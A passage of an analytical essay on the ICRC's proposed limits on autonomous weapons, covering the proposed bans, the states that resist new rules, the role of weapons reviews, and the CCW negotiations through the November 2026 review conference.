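The second prohibition covers autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The ICRC, which had said only "perhaps" to this in 2018, now recommended it. It relied on the ethical case and on the difficulty of writing a target profile that spares civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also had a precedent in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which their victims set off in much the same way. As far as the ICRC knew, no armed force was using any other autonomous weapon against people, so states would have had little to give up. That might change, because some border "sentry guns" already selected human targets and needed only an operator's permission to fire, and developers were offering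 versions that could fire without it.

A ban on targeting people leaves open whether weapons may target objects with people inside. The paper contrasts weapons aimed at people with weapons aimed at "unmanned military objects such as missiles", and crewed vehicles do not clearly fit either category. Maurer named tanks as an example of a permissible type of target in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech that introduced the position. The ICRC therefore seems to have treated a tank as an object even with soldiers inside, although its ethical argument also applies to those soldiers.

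Autonomous weapons outside the two bans would remain lawful within limits, and the ICRC wanted states to combine several:

- *Type of target.* States could restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. A lorry or a house may become a military objective and then stop being one while the weapon is still searching.
- *Duration, area and scale.* Shorter missions, smaller areas and fewer strikes would help the user to judge a specific attack, because less can change after launch.
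- *Situation.* States could confine use to places without civilians. Maurer gave the example of a weapon that mistakes buses for troop transports and strikes them across a wide area.
- *Human supervision.* Someone would have to be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

The ICRC did not suggest a maximum flight time or search area, leaving negotiators to set those numbers. It introduced the restrictions on targets and situations with "such as", so states could choose different ones. It based the four types of limit on how armed forces already use autonomous weapons. It feared that this practice would change, since turning many remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones would take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

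Requiring supervision would probably reduce the military usefulness of autonomous weapons more than the other limits would. The ICRC's paper lists one military attraction of autonomy as the ability to keep attacking when an enemy cuts communications, but nobody can remotely supervise a weapon that has lost its link. The paper does not address whether strict limits on place and time could make up for the lack of supervision.

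In the invented example, the bans might not cover the loitering munition, since it targets a vehicle and its user may understand it well. But the proposed limits would rule out an unsupervised six-hour search of a district where 500 civilians live. The commander would have to find an area without civilians, shorten and narrow the search, and have someone monitor it who could call it off.

### Why the ICRC now wanted a treaty

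Until 2021 the ICRC had deliberately left open what form the limits should take. That year it argued that only binding rules would provide "legal certainty and stability", and that without them new practices might weaken the protection that IHL already gives. It wanted a treaty to settle states' disagreements about what existing law required of someone using an autonomous weapon, and to add rules based on ethics, such as the ban on targeting people. Maurer pointed out that states had previously banned other weapons in advance, such as blinding lasers.

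Most of these reasons were available in 2019, when the ICRC was already saying that existing rules did not provide all the answers. But after the SIPRI project, the ICRC could say in more detail what the rules should contain, and its paper cites that project and the ICRC's earlier analysis as the basis for its recommendations. Diplomacy had also progressed. In SafeGround's *Stay In Command*, an interview recorded shortly before the announcement, Davison said that most states wanted binding rules and that governments were converging on the kinds of measures needed. Davison called it "crunch time", with a CCW review conference due at the end of the year. The timing suggests that the ICRC wanted to influence that conference, though its paper says only that the conference was a key moment.

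The ICRC still supported weaker measures, namely political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria, and said that these could reinforce a treaty. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021), experts said that the announcement would reshape the international discussion. Article 36 welcomed both the call for law and the structure of the proposed rules, but it was not neutral, since the ICRC's paper cites Article 36's 2019 policy note on targeting people.

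### Durham's part in the change

Durham led the department throughout these six years, but the documents credit other people with the work. Lawand and Dörmann are the only ICRC speakers named above for the CCW meetings from 2015 to 2019. The seven ICRC staff members at the 2018 technical meeting included Lawand, Davison and Goussac but not Durham, and the acknowledgements in the SIPRI report do not mention her. Maurer also did not name her when he presented the 2021 position.

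Durham may still have been involved, since directors often leave drafting and technical meetings to their staff. A decision to ask states for a treaty would normally pass through the head of law and policy. Consistent with that, Durham recalled in 2025 that she had worked on the call, but she did not say whether she proposed the change, argued for either ban or approved what her staff had prepared.

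## The states that say existing law is enough, and the points in dispute

The ICRC's 2021 proposal did not persuade the military powers whose weapons it would restrict most. They still oppose new binding rules or are in no hurry to negotiate them. They argue that IHL already covers autonomous weapons, that each state can decide how to comply, and that new bans could rule out useful technology too early. None of them argues for weapons without any human control.

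### The opposing states

A US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a ship's missile defences may need less human judgement than a strike in a city. The directive is national policy, which a later administration can rewrite.

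American diplomats sounded cooperative at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for that November's review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript whose wording may contain small errors, they praised the GGE for explaining why control and human judgement were necessary. They wanted more years of talks on how existing rules apply, and voluntary exchanges where states would describe their own practice.

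Elsewhere the American government has been less willing to accept limits. In 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's condition that its products not be used for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The contract dispute doesn't establish this on its own, since a government can refuse a supplier's terms and still follow its own directive, but it suggests that Washington wants to set any limits itself.

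Russia told the September 2026 meeting that its position had not changed. It considers IHL fully applicable and sees no convincing argument for preventive bans or restrictions. It also calls human control an important means of complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control.

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. At the September meeting, Britain asked for a new mandate with broad support and did not ask for treaty negotiations. India wanted the experts to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Israel said little except that the group's work did not prejudge the form of any outcome. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate told the GGE's final session that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding treaty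 nor the basis for one.

### Does the law require human control?

All these states have now accepted the word "control". The GGE's final report, which the group adopted by consensus in September 2026, affirms that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law when using autonomous weapons. States still disagree about what that commits them to. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant, direct human control.

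On this view, an attack must be lawful, and human control is one way of making it so. The US military's law of war manual says that the rules of attack bind people and not weapons. The ICRC starts from the same premise, but that premise can also support the opposite conclusion, that a commander may use a weapon whenever there are good grounds to expect a lawful result, because the weapon itself has no legal judgements to make. The ICRC replies that the commander must judge the specific attack, and that a general expectation about the weapon's performance is not such a judgement.

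Some defenders of autonomy go further and argue that programming a weapon is a form of human control. They say a commander who restricts a munition to tanks in one valley for ten minutes has controlled it, perhaps more reliably than an officer controls a frightened soldier. Italy's reading of the GGE report is compatible with this argument, since its delegate said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". The ICRC can hardly reject the argument altogether, because its own proposed limits on targets, area and duration work in the same way.

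The argument is weaker once the situation changes, because instructions can cover only what the commander foresaw, while the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch. In the invented example, the carrier still fits the instructions when it drives past a full market. A commander could reply that the market was foreseeable and that the settings should have excluded it. That is a good reason for tighter settings, but a commander who gives it also accepts that the permitted area and duration matter legally, which is most of what the ICRC wants states to write down.

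The GGE's report doesn't settle how tight the settings must be. An earlier draft contained more detailed measures for exercising control, and in August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that level of detail. In September the ICRC called the final version a "missed opportunity" because it restated general rules without giving developers and users specific operational guidance. Norway regretted that states had dropped a requirement for a person to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. A state could therefore endorse the report and still argue that a six-hour unsupervised search was under human control.

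### Are weapons reviews enough?

If existing law is sufficient, states have to rely heavily on weapons reviews to apply it to new technology. In a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, officials ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects. They consider test results and how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. They may approve it with conditions, such as a rule against using it in towns, but they cannot decide in advance whether every later attack will be lawful.

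Few states are known to review new weapons regularly. Common estimates put the number at around 20, although more than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not joined, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell how strict they are or whether two countries would reach the same conclusion about the same weapon.

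Autonomous weapons also put a strain on the testing. Suppose that a weapon identifies its target correctly in 300 independent trials. A weapon with a true error rate of 1% would manage that only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers could therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, but only in conditions like those of the trials. The result may no longer apply if an enemy disguises vehicles or fights in different terrain, or if the software is updated. It may also no longer apply if the system keeps learning in the field, as the ICRC warned in 2018.

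States have not agreed on when a modified weapon needs another review. In September 2026, the United States and France both said this needed more work, and Ireland was disappointed that the GGE had removed a passage on it. Turkey said each country should carry out reviews according to its own obligations, which for Turkey do not include Article 36.

The ICRC has long asked for better reviews, but as a complement to agreed limits. A thorough review could keep an unreliable weapon out of service, but it could not resolve a disagreement about how much supervision the law requires, because reviewers apply their own government's interpretation. Austria made a similar point when it warned at the September meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty would also need national reviewers, as supporters of reviews can point out, but those reviewers would have common rules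 to apply.

### Could machines spare more civilians?

The strongest humanitarian argument against new restrictions is that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The United States made this case in a 2018 paper for the GGE, citing munitions that disable themselves if they miss, software that alerts commanders to civilians, and automated targeting that strikes more accurately. It added that a robot might not have to fire as quickly in self-defence as a soldier whose life is at risk. Russia told the September 2026 meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce the harm that IHL is meant to limit.

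Some of these benefits do not depend on letting a machine choose the target. A commander can use software that warns of civilians, or a munition that disables itself after missing, while a person still selects what to attack. The ICRC's proposed bans would not prohibit either. The argument applies only where autonomous selection itself improves the result, for example because software recognises a military radar more reliably than a tired operator does.

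Even then, fewer mistakes per strike might not mean fewer mistakes in total. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and hit the wrong target in 5% of them. If autonomous weapons carry out 400 strikes and err in 2%, they hit eight wrong targets instead of five. These numbers are invented, but a force that needs fewer people for each weapon could well carry out more strikes. But the comparison could favour autonomous weapons if their strikes replaced heavy shelling.

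The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) replies that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts have not brought better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning against assuming that advanced weapons will make wars less harmful. But it doesn't show that the weapons caused the harm, because the outcome also depends on where armies fight, whom they decide to attack and how much civilian harm they accept. A proper test would compare human and autonomous targeting in similar attacks, and the public record contains no such comparison.

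The best-documented recent cases do not provide the comparison either. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, people chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on, its software could keep tracking and strike even if jamming cut its link to the operator, which made the attack harder to stop.

Under the GGE's new working description of these weapons, such a drone might not count as autonomous. The group's chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. It excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. It covers a weapon that is given only a category, such as "tanks", and selects which ones to strike. A drone that flew to an airbase and selected among the bombers there would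 be a harder case.

In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used drones in 2020 that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed someone on its own. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not widely. Both sides' claims about how such weapons affect civilians are still mostly predictions.

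### Should states ban weapons that target people?

The precision argument matters most for weapons aimed at people, because the ICRC would ban these however accurate they became. IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants, so critics can ask why the law should protect a fighter from an autonomous weapon but not from a sniper or an artillery shell. A government that rejects the ICRC's dignity argument may see no reason for the difference if the weapon can recognise civilians and people who are surrendering.

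In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC argued mainly from practical risks. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. There may be exceptions, such as a fenced strip between two armies that nobody else can enter, though a soldier could still try to surrender there.

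The paper's other two reasons depend less on accuracy. The first is that police and security forces might adopt the weapons. Human rights law lets them use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a target profile is a poor way to decide whether force against an individual meets that standard. The second is that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify the weapons. A treaty would not bind criminals, but if fewer states made such weapons, there would be fewer to steal or copy.

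The ICRC proposed a text that would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned them. A second proposal would limit all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC had suggested in 2021. The ICRC's examples of such objects still include tanks, even though they have people inside.

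States had already considered the second restriction. It appeared in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of that December, with a note that nothing had consensus until everything did, but it had been dropped by the following summer. The final report contains neither of the ICRC's proposals, nor the ban on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC has wanted since 2021. The ICRC says that such a ban had broad support throughout the group's three years of work, but the group's rules required consensus.

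### The talks from 2021 to 2026

The December 2021 review conference took place seven months after the ICRC called for a treaty and was the last while Durham was director. The GGE had reportedly made progress towards a set of limits, but Russia and other opponents prevented it from submitting a report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

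In 2023 states gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. By September 2025, 42 states considered its working draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Brazil made a similar appeal on behalf of 47 states.

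The final session went on past midnight. Its chair gives the date of adoption as Friday 4 September 2026, while Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both can be right, because the chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late without missing its deadline.

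Besides the working description and the passage on control, the report includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL and measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. But according to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. States removed references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but several governments also described similar losses at the preparatory meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

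The ICRC still thought the text strong enough to start negotiations. Its representative told the preparatory meeting that the group's mandate was finished, then jokingly went through about a dozen synonyms, including "consummated", and concluded that it was an ex-mandate. The point was serious, because the likely alternative to negotiations was more discussion by the same group. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate, including 70 of the 128 CCW members. In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but for states that support a treaty, which does not necessarily mean they were ready to begin negotiations at once.

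At the November review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Løvold reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Russia had also used procedure in November 2024, when its demands for restrictions on observers forced the annual CCW meeting to proceed informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages, first offering "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and later dropping the presumption.

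On 21 November, states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which called only for elements of an instrument, but it does not commit any state to binding rules or to either of the ICRC's bans. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might not go far enough, ABC News reported.

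Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Singapore had made the main argument against this in September, saying that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also preferred to keep them in the CCW. Durham accepted the same weakness in the nuclear ban treaty for the sake of the norm it set. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise establish the ban on targeting people as a norm, but it would leave Russia and the United States free to decide how much human control is enough.
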